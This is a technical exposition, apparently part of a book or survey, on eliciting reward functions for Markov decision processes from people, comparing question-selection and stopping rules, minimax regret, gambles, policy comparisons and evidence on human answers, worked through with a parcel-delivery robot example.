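A pair has zero weight if neither policy ever visits it, because its reward then has no effect on the loss that the program is meant to reduce.

Suppose the robot's reward function also includes a penalty for bumping into a shelf in the basement, where none of the three policies goes, and the penalty is known only to be between 0 and 10. This interval is wider than the one for c, so the program asks about it first under the largest-gap rule. By the time the program has asked its three questions about scratches, it has also asked four about the basement. Under the current-solution rule, it doesn't ask about the basement at all.

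The advantage of the largest-gap rule is a guaranteed limit on the number of questions it needs. For one-off decisions with n unknown numbers, Boutilier and colleagues prove that it reduces minimax regret to ε after at most about n · log₂(m/ε) questions, where m measures the total width of the initial intervals. No rule can do better in the worst case.

The uniform bound on reward errors gives a similar result for MDPs. If no interval is wider than Δ, setting each reward to the midpoint of its interval gives an error of at most Δ/2 per reward, so the best policy for those estimates has a max regret of at most Δ/(1 − γ). Suppose there are 50 rewards, each between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.95, so that no policy can earn more than 20. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the program must narrow every interval to 0.05 or less. This takes five questions per reward, each halving the interval, or 250 questions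 in total. With 900 rewards it takes 4,500.

The current-solution rule has no such guarantee, and it can also waste questions. It weights each gap by how often one policy visits a pair, but regret depends on the difference between the two policies' visit frequencies. Suppose each of the robot's three policies crosses a doorway a discounted total of 12 times, and the reward for crossing is between −1 and 0. The doorway's weighted gap is then 12 × 1 = 12. Once the manager has said that c is at most 2, the weighted gap for scratches is at most 4 × 2 = 8, so the program asks about the doorway next, although no answer could change any policy's regret. Weighting each gap by the difference between f and g would avoid this, but the 2009 experiments did not include that rule.

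### Simulated interviews

Regan and Boutilier first tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. For each MDP, they drew a true reward function and a set of bounds at random, then used the true rewards to answer the program's questions. After each answer, they recorded the policy's max regret, worst-case value and true regret. A program interviewing a real person could not compute the true regret.

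With the current-solution rule, the program needed fewer than 50 questions on average to find a near-optimal policy, and fewer than 100 to prove that it had an optimal one. That is fewer than two questions per reward, while narrowing a reward to within 1% of its initial range takes seven.

Under the current-solution rule, the program left most of the reward function unspecified. At the end of the interviews, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. The 20 MDPs had 1,000 state-action pairs in total, and the program asked nothing about most of them and up to eight questions about a few. The largest-gap rule cut the total length to 15.6% of the original, but regret fell more slowly, so a program can learn much more about the rewards and still recommend a worse policy.

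The second test used the server-allocation problem, which has 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of the total.

This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the problem has far fewer than 900 independent unknowns. The reward consists of each server's utility at each combination of resources and demand, minus a penalty for taking resources away. Two servers with four resource levels and three demand levels have only 24 utilities between them, so 200 questions is about eight per utility. The tests bounded each of the 900 rewards separately, and asking about the utilities directly might have taken fewer questions.

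### Why maximin asks worse questions

Regan and Boutilier also ran both rules with maximin in place of minimax regret. For the current-solution rule, this means weighting each gap by the visit frequencies of the policy with the best worst-case value. Maximin needs much less computing time, but its policies had far higher true regret. Minimax regret with the current-solution rule soon overtook both maximin versions even on worst-case value, which maximin maximises, because its questions removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

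Maximin can go wrong when the program asks only about what its current policy does. A cautious policy avoids anything that might be bad, so the program never finds out if the risk is small. In the parcel robot example, when c could be anywhere between 0 and 4, the maximin policy is Slow, which never scratches the floor. The weight for scratches is then 0 × 4 = 0, so the program does not ask about them. It stays with Slow, which earns 6 when the true c is 0.8, while Medium would earn 7.2.

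In the server problem, the maximin questions were spread too widely, covering just over 68% of the state-action pairs, compared with 12% for minimax regret.

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of question matters, but weaker evidence about how long a real interview would take. The simulated users never made mistakes, hesitated or got tired, and their true rewards always lay within the initial bounds. Exact answers are more plausible in the server problem, where each answer comes from a program that runs its own optimisation and simulation. The MDPs were also small, and the random ones may have more irrelevant rewards than a problem whose designer has already removed unimportant details.

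The 2006 experiments on one-off decisions had the same limits but covered larger problems. Boutilier and colleagues compared the current-solution rule with a method that works out the effect of both answers to every midpoint question before choosing one, which takes much longer to compute. On problems small enough for the comparison, the current-solution rule reduced regret almost as much per question. On a car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers, it took 83 seconds to choose each question. Its questions were almost as good when the computation was limited to five seconds.

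An even faster rule is to find the best option when every utility is at its upper bound and the best option when every utility is at its lower bound, then ask about the widest interval that affects either option. It did nearly as well and took 0.1 seconds per question. A program can therefore choose good questions without an exact solution, but it needs a valid bound on regret to know when to stop.

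### Which number to put in the question

Asking at the midpoint makes no use of the available information about the policies. The robot's best policy changes only at c = 2/3 and c = 2, so it makes sense to ask about those values. The manager says that c is at most 2, and then that it is more than 2/3. Medium is the best policy between these points, so its max regret is 0 after two questions. Asking at midpoints took three questions to reduce minimax regret to 1/3, and would take a fourth, at 0.75, to reach zero.

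Two break-even questions are enough for any value of c, and one is enough if c is above 2. Midpoint questions never fall exactly on 2/3, so if c were very close to 2/3, the program might need many of them to prove which policy is best. A manager's uncertainty is also less of a problem at a break-even point. If the manager can say only that c is within 0.1 of 2/3, Fast and Medium both have a max regret of only 0.3, and the program can stop.

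Chajewska and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that have a prior. When the unknown utilities are independent, the most valuable single question about any one of them is always at a point where two policies tie. Suppose the program asks whether a utility is above or below b, and would choose policy A if it is below and policy B if it is above. If A and B tie at some other value, the program would choose the worse policy whenever the utility lies between b and that value. Asking about the value where they tie removes this mistake.

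When there is no prior, Wang and Boutilier suggest judging a question by its less helpful answer. By this standard, the robot should first ask whether c is at most 1, because either answer reduces minimax regret from 2 to 2/3. Asking whether c is at most 2 would reduce it to 0 if the answer is no, but only to 4/3 if the answer is yes. A manager who tolerates a regret of up to 1 would therefore need only one question when starting at 1, but might need two when starting at 2.

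Under this standard, the program can get stuck when there are several unknowns. Suppose the robot must commit to one of three untested routes, each worth somewhere between 0 and 1. Any choice could turn out to be worth 1 less than another route. If the manager says that the first route is worth at least 0.5, choosing it limits the loss to 0.5. But if the manager says it is worth less, the other two routes are as uncertain as before, and the max regret is still 1. Likewise, no other first question is guaranteed to reduce the max regret, so the program stops without asking anything.

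Wang and Boutilier's first remedy is to average the improvements from the two answers. This can lead the program to ask at the very end of an interval, where one answer would be extremely helpful but can't occur. Their final rule weights each improvement by the probability of the answer, and it did considerably better than the other two in their tests. This rule needs an assumption about how likely the answers are, even though the recommendation itself is still based on worst-case regret.

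Working out the effect of both answers is practical when the list of decisions is short. But an MDP has an enormous number of policies, and computing minimax regret for each possible answer to each possible question would take far too long, so there is good reason to accept the cruder current-solution rule for choosing which reward to ask about. Once the program has chosen a reward, asking about a break-even point may still be better than asking about the midpoint.

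### A good policy may come long before the proof

In the robot's first interview, the program recommended Medium, the best policy, before it asked anything. The manager's answers to three questions lowered the guaranteed limit on regret from 2 to 2/3, but the actual regret rose from 0 to 0.27 because the program mixed in some Fast to protect against values of c that turned out to be wrong.

The gap also appears in the 2009 results, where the program used about half of its questions to prove that a policy it had already found was good. No program can avoid these extra questions by checking the true regret, since computing it requires the true reward. The proof may not be worth much if a building manager can test a policy for a week and easily change it, but it is worth more for a system that is difficult to change once it is in use.

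Later questions also tend to improve the guarantee by less than earlier ones. In the car-rental problem, Boutilier and colleagues chose initial bounds that put minimax regret at about 18% of the value of the best option. The first 80 questions reduced it to below 2% on average, and it took about 80 more to reduce it almost to zero. A customer who accepts a possible loss of 2% can therefore stop after about half the questions. The dementia-prompting interviews followed the same pattern.

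### Stopping when a question costs too much

A tolerance sets how good the guarantee must be, but it does not depend on how hard the questions are. The alternative is to assign each question a cost, in the same units as the rewards, and stop when the next question is worth less than its cost.

Given a prior over reward functions, a question is worth its expected value of information, which is the expected value of the best policy after hearing the answer minus the expected value of the best policy now. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would leave the program with the same policy.

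Under the uniform prior on the robot's c, Medium and Slow are tied at 6 deliveries before any questions. The program's first question is whether c is at most 2. If the answer is yes, the average c is 1 and Medium is worth 7. If it is no, Slow is worth 6. The two answers are equally likely, so the question raises the expected value from 6 to 6.5. After a yes, asking whether c is at most 2/3 adds another third of a delivery.

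If answering each question is as bad for the manager as losing 0.4 of a delivery, the Bayesian program should ask the first question and stop after either answer. After a yes, it recommends Medium, which then has an expected loss of 1/3. But Medium would still lose 2 if scratches turned out not to matter, so a program with a tolerance of 0.5 would continue. If each question were only as bad as losing 0.1 of a delivery, the Bayesian program would also ask the second question, and both programs would find the best policy.

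Wang and Boutilier note that a program without a prior can also compare a question's cost with the predicted reduction in minimax regret. This comparison can overstate the question's value. The three midpoint questions reduced the robot's minimax regret by 5/3, but the manager would have had at least as much reward by skipping them and installing Medium. The reduction fairly measures a question's value only if the manager values the guarantee itself, for example because someone else will hold the manager responsible for the worst case.

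### Looking more than one question ahead

Weighing the value of one question at a time against the burden of asking it can end an interview too early. Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes. Six are arranged in a circle, and the user values two neighbouring ones at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at 0.1 or less. The program does not know which two the user prefers. The seventh is a safe outcome worth 0.7 to 0.8. The program can choose the safe outcome or any neighbouring pair, and if it chooses a pair, chance decides which of the two the user gets.

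At first the safe outcome is best, with an average value of 0.75. If the program asks about one outcome and the user likes it, the other favourite could be on either side. Choosing a pair that contains the known favourite is then worth 0.725 on average, still less than 0.75. No single answer changes the decision, so a program that looks only one question ahead assigns no value to any question and asks none. But three accurate answers are always enough to identify the pair, which is worth 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, asking all three would gain 0.2 and lose 0.06.

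To avoid this mistake, Boutilier models the interview itself as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the hidden state is the user's utility function. The program can either ask a question, which carries a penalty and has a known probability of getting a wrong answer, or make a decision, which ends the interview. The value of asking a question includes the value of the questions that might follow it. Solving the POMDP also gives the stopping rule, which is to stop when some decision is worth more than every question.

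This problem is hard to solve because the hidden state is a list of continuous numbers, and the program must keep a probability distribution over all such lists. Boutilier used an approximation that took over three hours to train for only four outcomes and six decisions. Once trained, the program chose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It generally asked few questions, but because the approximation was too loose, it often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense.

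A tolerance protects against stopping too early in this example. The safe outcome could be worth 0.3 less than the best pair, so a program with a tolerance of 0.1 would keep asking questions until it could rule out such a loss. It may still ask them in a poor order, since both of Regan and Boutilier's rules are based only on the current state of the interview. When the program has no trustworthy prior, combining a tolerance with a simple rule for choosing questions seems the more practical choice. If the person's time is short, the program can also limit the number of questions and report the remaining max regret.

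### When the program does not know the dynamics

Both selection rules rely on knowing how the world works. If Fast's discounted total of scratches is again uncertain, between 3 and 5, the break-even point between Fast and Medium could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Even if the manager knew that c was exactly 0.8, Fast could be worth anything from 6 to 7.6, while Medium is worth 7.2. No question about preferences can settle the choice, so the robot has to drive fast for a while and count the scratches.

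Regan and Boutilier allow questions about any state and action, so their program can get information without visiting any states. A system that learns by acting can usually show people only what it has already done, so it must explore to have something useful to ask about.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder problem for simulated robot arms. Its system starts without a reward function, a model of the dynamics or any recorded data, and learns the reward from pairwise comparisons of ten-step stretches of behaviour. It trains several neural networks on the same answers and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree, instead of using a feasible set. It also uses disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty about the dynamics and long-term value.

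While it is still collecting answers, the system plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again. It scores a plan of H steps by

Σ_t γ^t · (predicted reward + λ₁ · reward uncertainty + λ₂ · dynamics uncertainty) + γ^H · (predicted later value + λ₃ · value uncertainty)

where the sum covers the steps of the plan and the λs are weights that the system adjusts as it learns. Uncertainty raises the score, so the robot tries things that might be good. This is the opposite of maximin, which would keep the robot away from them.

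To choose a comparison, the system takes two stretches of past behaviour, and each reward network predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first. The pair's score is the average of these probabilities plus their standard deviation, and the system asks about the pairs with the highest scores. This is a strange measure of how informative a question is, because a pair scores 1 both when every network is certain that the person will prefer the first stretch and when half are certain of that and half are certain of the opposite. In the first case, the answer would teach the system almost nothing.

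Even so, the rule worked better than two common alternatives on the difficult tasks where Nabail and colleagues compared them. One alternative selects the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most, and the other selects the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict from the networks. In a door-opening task, the second had an average success rate of 0.1%. A likely reason is that many pairs are hard to predict because both stretches of behaviour are equally useless. Favouring behaviour that looks good keeps the questions close to what a good policy would do, much as the current-solution rule does by using visit frequencies.

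The main tests covered ten tasks, such as closing a window and hammering a nail. A program with access to the true reward answered every comparison. The table shows success rates averaged over all of training, so a system that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late.

| Version of the system | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
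| No bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| No bonus for dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Ordinary choice of comparisons | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

Changing how the system chose its questions made the largest single difference. Giving the robot a bonus for exploring uncertain dynamics also mattered a lot, but a bonus for exploring where the reward was uncertain had little effect on average. Success rates varied widely between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, two methods from 2022 that do not learn a model of the dynamics, reached 60.8% and 61.6%. RUNE also gives a bonus for reward uncertainty, so such a bonus is evidently not enough by itself.

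The system stops asking after a fixed budget of comparisons, which ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering. It then switches from planning to a policy it learned along the way. A budget makes the effort predictable but not the quality of the result. Even with 10,000 answers, the system averaged only 29.9% success at hammering. These budgets are much larger than the 100 or 200 questions in the 2009 tests, but the reward here is a neural network over continuous positions and movements, while the earlier reward was a table with a few hundred entries.

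Nabail and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total loss over a long series of attempts. Under their assumptions, this total grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average loss per attempt eventually approaches zero. A user cannot tell from the bound how much the current policy could lose after 500 answers. The bound also assumes reliable uncertainty estimates from a different kind of statistical model than the neural networks in the experiments, and it does not account for errors from learning rewards through comparisons.

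One of their additional tests suggests that disagreement between networks can't replace max regret. They reversed the sign of the uncertainty bonus after training, so that the robot would avoid plans it was unsure about. This should have made the robot more dependable if disagreement were a good measure of risk, but success at pressing a coffee-machine button fell from 86.2% to 51.0%, and success at sweeping an object into a hole fell from 36.4% to 6.4%. The researchers suspect that their uncertainty estimates are useful for deciding what to explore but not reliable for judging risk. A program could use them to choose its next question, but it would need other evidence to decide when to stop.

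## Choosing what people are asked about

The manager can answer a bound query with a yes or a no, but must still understand the number in it. "Is the reward for a scratch at least −2?" means little to someone who has never seen the reward function. The program could instead describe two sets of events, or two ways of running the robot, and ask which one the manager prefers. Regan and Boutilier note that these answers also become linear constraints on the reward, so the program can compute minimax regret the same way for any of these queries. The choice between them depends on which questions people can answer reliably and how many possible reward functions each answer rules out.

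### A single reward as a gamble

To rephrase a bound query as a standard gamble, as Regan and Boutilier suggest, the program needs two outcomes whose rewards it already knows, one better than the outcome in question and one worse. The gamble gives the better one with probability p and the worse one otherwise. To ask whether the reward is at least b, the program sets p so that

b = p · (better reward) + (1 − p) · (worse reward)

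If the person would rather have the outcome in question for certain, its reward is at least b.

A scratch is the worst outcome in the robot example, so it has to be part of the gamble. The manager chooses between an uneventful step, with a reward of 0, and a gamble that results in a delivery with probability p and a scratch otherwise. The gamble's average reward is p − (1 − p)c, so the manager should accept it if c is at most p/(1 − p). Setting p = 2/3 tests whether c is at most 2, and setting p = 2/5 tests whether c is at most 2/3. These two questions test c against both break-even points without mentioning rewards to the manager.

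The conversion assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, cites strong psychological evidence that people systematically depart from this. It shows that standard elicitation can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes risky choices better. In that theory, people tend to give large probabilities too little weight. Suppose the manager considers a scratch as bad as losing 1.6 deliveries, but treats a 2/3 chance of a delivery as if it were 1/2. The gamble at p = 2/3 has an average reward of 0.13, so it is worth accepting, but it looks slightly bad to the manager, who refuses it. The program then infers that c is above 2 and recommends Slow with a max regret of 0, although Medium would be worth 0.4 more.

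The program can avoid probabilities here because deliveries add up. It can ask "Would you accept one scratch in exchange for two more deliveries?" and the answer is also yes exactly when c is at most 2. This requires a unit that can occur more than once and is worth the same each time. Medicine often has no such unit, since a patient recovers from an illness only once.

### Breaking a reward into parts

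When an outcome has several features, its reward may be the sum of a separate contribution from each. This property is additive independence, and the usual way to write it is

reward = Σ λ_i · v_i(x_i)

Here x_i is the level of feature i. The local value function v_i runs from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the scaling factor λ_i measures how much the whole range from worst to best matters. Boutilier illustrates this with cars. Red is the buyer's favourite colour and two doors the favourite body style, so both score 1, and a 280-horsepower engine scores 0.7. With scaling factors of 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for body style and 0.5 for engine, a car with all three is worth 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. Three colours, four body styles and three engines make 36 possible cars, but the buyer only has to supply six numbers, which are four local values between 0 and 1 and two scaling factors (the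 third follows because they add up to 1).

Most of the questions are about local values and involve a single feature, which matters because people struggle to consider more than five or six at once. To find the value of blue, the program asks whether the buyer would rather have blue for certain or a gamble between red and grey, with the rest of the car the same. Only the scaling factors require the buyer to think about whole cars. For colour, the buyer chooses between a red car that is the worst in every other respect and a gamble between the best possible car and the worst. The buyer in the example is indifferent when the gamble gives a 0.2 probability of the best car.

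Suppose the robot's manager distinguishes shallow scratches, with penalty s, from deep ones, with penalty d. The program asks, "Would you rather have a shallow scratch for certain, or a 30% chance of a deep one?" If the manager prefers the shallow scratch, then s ≤ 0.3d. This constraint is linear in the two unknown penalties, so the program can add it directly to the constraints that define the feasible set. The program then needs to compare only deep scratches with deliveries to put both penalties on the same scale as deliveries.

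According to Boutilier, an additive form exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every level of every feature the same probability. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances that the robot delivers a parcel cleanly or scratches the floor without delivering, and another gives equal chances that it does both or neither. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of a delivery and a 50% chance of a scratch, so under an additive reward both are worth (1 − c)/2. A manager who forgives a scratch more easily when the parcel arrives would prefer the second lottery, and the program would then need another unknown for the combination.

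In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed ways to choose questions for MDPs with additive rewards, and exact and approximate algorithms for computing robust policies. They tested these methods on server allocation and assistive technology problems, which suit additive rewards. In the server problem, each server can only report its own utility at a given level of resources, so every question has to be about an individual part of the reward.

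### Comparing collections of rewards

People can often rank outcomes without putting numbers on them. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) describes a planner that starts from such a ranking and asks further questions only when it needs the answers. For the robot, a scratch is worse than an uneventful step, which is worse than a delivery. The program can set the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1, which leaves an unknown reward x for the uneventful step. In the earlier units, x is c/(1 + c), so the break-even points c = 2/3 and c = 2 become x = 2/5 and x = 2/3, which are the probabilities in the two gambles.

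Value iteration is a form of dynamic programming that sweeps through all the states repeatedly, working backwards from the last step. For each state, the interactive version stores a list of the expected discounted number of each kind of reward instead of a single value.

1. For each action, add the action's own reward to the discounted average of the lists for the next states.
2. Compare the result with the best list so far. For every rank, count the rewards at that rank or higher. If one list has at least as many at every rank, it is at least as good whatever the numbers are.
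3. If that doesn't settle the matter, use a linear program to check whether one list is at least as good as the other under every feasible reward.
4. If neither list passes this test, ask the person which collection of rewards they would rather have, and add the answer to the feasible set.

The sweeps stop when the lists hardly change any more.

Suppose the program has to compare a delivery and a scratch with two uneventful steps. The first collection has a delivery, but it also has a scratch, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which is better. If the manager prefers the delivery and the scratch, c is at most 1. The program might later need to compare three deliveries and two scratches with five uneventful steps. Since c is at most 1, 3 − 2c is at least 1, and the linear program can settle this comparison without another question.

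Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. In practice, it is much smaller than the number of comparisons. The server problem has 900 state-action pairs, and at γ = 0.95 the reward from one more step is discounted to less than a thousandth of its value after about 135 sweeps. That many sweeps would require over 120,000 comparisons, but in tests by Gilbert and colleagues the person had to answer fewer than 200 of them on average.

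*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* cuts this number further with three changes. First, the program waits to ask questions until it has the lists for all the actions in a state, because if one beats all the rest, it doesn't need to compare the others. Second, it chooses the order of its questions. The best of three methods drew 5,000 random reward functions from the feasible set and asked the question that divided them most evenly. Third, it tolerates small errors in early sweeps, which later sweeps can correct. The table shows the average number of questions as each change is added.

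| Version | Server allocation | Dementia prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 170 |
| Questions delayed | 109 | 115 |
| Order chosen as well | 87 | 78 |
| Small early errors allowed as well | 66 | 71 |

On random MDPs with ten kinds of reward and 300 states, the changes reduced the number of questions from about 120 to 40. Adding kinds of reward increased the number of questions much more than adding states did.

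Regan and Boutilier's bound queries took about 200 questions for server allocation and 60 for dementia prompting, so comparing collections took far fewer in one problem and slightly more in the other. This comparison is rough because the tests used different random rewards and transitions. Interactive value iteration also started with a complete ranking of the rewards, and the table leaves out the questions needed to produce it. Sorting ten rewards takes at least 22 pairwise comparisons in the worst case. On the other hand, the program looks for a good action in every state, including states that the final policy never visits.

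The questions may also be harder to answer than they look. Because the lists contain discounted averages, the manager might have to compare 3.7 deliveries and 0.5 scratches with 2.9 deliveries and 0.1 scratches. Gilbert and colleagues say that comparing collections is much less demanding than writing a reward function, but their tests used simulated answers.

Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016), in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, leave all the questions until after the planning. Their program first computes an approximate list of the nondominated policies, storing the expected discounted total of each unknown reward for each policy. It starts with the best policy for each reward alone and looks for changes of action that would improve it. It groups changes that push the totals in similar directions, applies each group together, and keeps only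 the policies at the outer corners of the resulting set. This step needs no user input, so the same list can serve many people, and the rewards don't have to be in order.

To find one user's favourite policy on the list, the program draws 1,000 feasible sets of weights at random. It then asks about the two policies between which the weights split most evenly. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, Medium beats Slow half the time and Fast beats Medium only a sixth of the time, so the program first asks "Medium or Slow?" If the manager says Slow, that rules out Fast too. Otherwise, one more question identifies the favourite. The drawback is that the list can contain thousands of policies when eight rewards are unknown.

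### Comparing whole policies

Asking the manager "Fast or Medium?" shows whether c exceeds 2/3, since Fast is worth 10 − 4c and Medium is worth 8 − c. The program doesn't have to work out the break-even point first, because the manager's choice between any two policies depends on which side of their break-even point c is on.

Comparing policies directly saves questions when there are several unknowns. Suppose each late delivery also carries a penalty l, somewhere between 0 and 1, and Fast has four fewer late deliveries than Medium. Fast is then better if 2 − 3c + 4l is positive. If the true values are c = 1.7 and l = 0.3, the largest-gap rule needs four midpoint questions, three about c and one about l, to prove that Medium is better. A direct comparison takes one question. Each midpoint question cuts the feasible set parallel to one of its sides, while the policy comparison cuts it along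 the slanted line where Fast and Medium tie.

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) build a complete procedure from such questions. Their model has k objectives, such as journey time and scenery for a route planner, each with a known, nonnegative reward. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these, with unknown weights. When the program shows two policies, the user names the better one if its value exceeds the other's by more than ε, and otherwise answers that the two are indistinguishable.

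1. Choose basis policies. The program finds the best policy for each objective alone and asks the user to compare them. The winner is the benchmark. The program then adds policies, without further questions, until it can write the expected totals of any policy as a combination of theirs.
2. Estimate ratios. For each of the other basis policies, the program finds out how many times as much as the benchmark it is worth to the user. A direct comparison shows only which is better, so the program mixes the better policy with a policy of doing nothing, which is worth 0. It adjusts the mixture by binary search until the user can't tell the two options apart.
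3. Recover the weights. Each ratio gives a linear equation. The program solves these for the weights, then plans as it would with a known reward.

The robot example doesn't strictly fit the model, because scratches are penalties, but the arithmetic is the same. Let Slow be the benchmark, worth 6, and suppose the true c is 0.8, so Medium is worth 7.2. The manager is then indifferent between always running Slow and running Medium with probability 5/6 (and otherwise leaving the robot off). Medium is therefore worth 6/5 times as much as Slow, and solving 8 − c = 1.2 × 6 gives c = 0.8. The question about this mixture is a standard gamble with policies as the outcomes, so anyone who misjudges probabilities may answer it wrongly too.

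Shao and colleagues choose the basis carefully because a poor one can hide the weight a user places on an objective. If two policies differ only slightly in one objective, the user can't tell them apart, and the program may treat that objective as irrelevant. The program therefore searches for policies that go as far as possible in a direction the earlier ones don't cover. Taking the best policy for each objective is not always enough, since their totals can be linearly dependent even when other policies would supply the missing information.

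The procedure needs on the order of k · log(k/ε) comparisons, where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference the user can detect. The number of questions therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. The guarantee on the resulting policy is weaker. Its loss is at most proportional to ε^(1/3), so halving the bound would require a user who can detect differences an eighth as large. Asking more questions doesn't reduce ε. In the basic version, the bound also has a factor that is exponential in the number of independent objectives, about 2,200 for three. A refined version ignores directions in which no policy goes far, and its factor is k^(13/6), or about 11 for three objectives. Both bounds also contain unspecified constants, so a program could not use them to check a tolerance.

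### Showing a policy as a few runs

A policy is a table of actions, and a manager can't judge Fast by reading the speeds it prescribes in every corridor. Single runs are easier to judge, but comparing them doesn't show how often each outcome happens. Suppose one policy makes either 12 deliveries or 2, depending on luck, while another always makes 8, and neither scratches the floor. The manager prefers the run with 12 to the run with 8, and the run with 8 to the run with 2. If the lucky run happens half the time, the first policy averages 7 deliveries and is worse than the steady one. If it happens nine times in ten, the first policy averages 11 and is better. The manager would give the same answers in both cases, so those answers can't show which policy is better.

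Shao and colleagues replace each policy with at most k + 1 runs that it could produce. Each run has a weight, and the weighted average of the runs' totals equals the policy's expected totals. The robot example counts two things, deliveries and scratches, so k is 2 and three runs are always enough. The Fast policy might appear as two equally weighted runs, one with 11 deliveries and 2 scratches and one with 9 deliveries and 6 scratches.

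The method relies on Carathéodory's theorem. Given k + 2 runs, the program can always shift the weights so that one drops to zero while the average stays the same, and then discard that run. Listing every possible run first would take far too long, so the program starts with single-step runs. It extends them by one step, reduces the set to k + 1, and repeats until the runs reach full length.

Drawing a few runs at random would be simpler, but the sample could miss rare events. A user who cares only about avoiding crashes would probably see no crash in a small sample from either of two cars, even if one crashes far more often.

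These sets can bring out preferences that the model can't represent. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a drive to the airport has a 90% chance of taking 40 minutes and otherwise takes three hours, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so a model with journey time as its only objective must rank it higher. Someone with a flight to catch would sensibly take the subway, and no weight on average journey time can explain that choice. The designer would have to add catching the flight as another objective.

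### Keeping reward apart from long-term value

A manager who gives the lift a high reward because a delivery usually follows has confused reward with long-term value. Some kinds of question make this mistake more likely than others.

| What the person compares | What a yes can tell the program about the robot | Proven limit on questions | Risk of counting later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uneventful step and a gamble | c ≤ 2 | About n · log₂(m/ε) for one-off decisions | High |
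| Levels of one feature | s ≤ 0.3d | Same form, with a smaller n | High |
| Collections of rewards | c ≤ 1 | Polynomial in the size of the MDP | Lower |
| Whole policies | c ≤ 2/3 | On the order of k · log(k/ε) | Lowest |

Regan and Boutilier observe that comparing policies directly allows a person to distinguish value from reward, though they consider it cognitively demanding. A whole policy already includes whatever follows from reaching the lift, so the manager doesn't have to account for it separately. Comparing runs has the same advantage, but runs may contain irrelevant detail, so Regan and Boutilier suggest summarising them by counting the events that carry rewards. To compare Fast and Medium, for example, the manager could be asked, "Ten deliveries and four scratches, or eight deliveries and one scratch?" However, the robot's totals are discounted, and the manager may read them as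 raw counts. Shao and colleagues avoid this by using runs of fixed length without discounting.

The mistake returns when runs stop partway. Suppose c is 0.8 and the manager watches two short clips. In the first, the robot delivers a parcel and scratches the floor, for a total reward of 0.2. The second ends as the robot reaches the lift with a parcel, for a total of 0. The manager prefers the second because a delivery is about to follow. The program infers that 1 − c is at most 0, so c is at least 1, which removes the true value from the feasible set. The ten-step comparisons that Nabail and colleagues used for robot arms could cause the same error, but their tests couldn't reveal it because a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. Telling the person that both clips continue identically from the same point would help, if the person can imagine it.

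Collections of rewards don't include places, so they give people less reason to think ahead. But interactive value iteration also relies on the initial ranking of rewards, which people can get wrong. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, where the task was to avoid hunger, one expert gave a higher reward for being only hungry than for being only thirsty. Weng and Zanuttini's algorithm would treat this order as correct and never ask about it.

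When the reward model is too simple, the form of the question can also change the answer. A manager might ignore one scratch but have to replace the floor after four. Their answer about a single scratch would then suggest a low c, while their answer to "Fast or Medium?" would suggest a high one. No single value of c is right, but the second answer is more useful because it concerns the decision the manager faces.

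### What is known about people's answers

Regan and Boutilier, in their 2009 tests, and Gilbert and colleagues, in theirs, had simulated users answer the questions. The theorems of Shao and colleagues assume a user who never errs by more than ε. These results show how much information correct answers provide, but not how often people would answer correctly.

In studies of standard gambles, the participants, mostly patients, answered least reliably near the point of indifference. Shao and colleagues' binary search brings its questions closer to that point, although it stops as soon as the user can't tell the options apart.

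*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) tested different ways of asking users to compare policies, with both simulated users and people. Each policy was described by its scores on several objectives. With pairwise questions, the person compares the winner so far with one new policy. With ranking, the person places each new policy in a list of all the earlier ones. With clustering, the person picks the best policy and sorts the others into groups of similar quality. Ranking gave better models of the user's preferences than pairwise questions, and people preferred it to the other two methods.

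The robot example shows why a ranking is more informative. A manager who ranks Medium first, Fast second and Slow third reveals that c is between 2/3 and 1. If Slow comes second instead, c is between 1 and 2. Comparing the winner with one new policy at a time would also identify Medium as the best, but the manager might never be asked to choose between Fast and Slow.

People may like a question format without answering it accurately. Accuracy is hard to measure in real people because nobody knows their true preferences, so Zintgraf and colleagues measured it with simulated users. They also let people reorder earlier options, and kept both answers when the new order contradicted the old one. Their statistical model treats such conflicts as noise, whereas a method that keeps only the reward functions consistent with every answer would have none left.

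They also favor comparing options over scoring them because earlier research found that relative judgments are easier to make and tend to be more consistent over time, while scores can shift with a person's mood. They show people only achievable options, since others could raise false hopes or waste questions. The robot's three policies are achievable, but a policy with ten deliveries and no scratches would not be.

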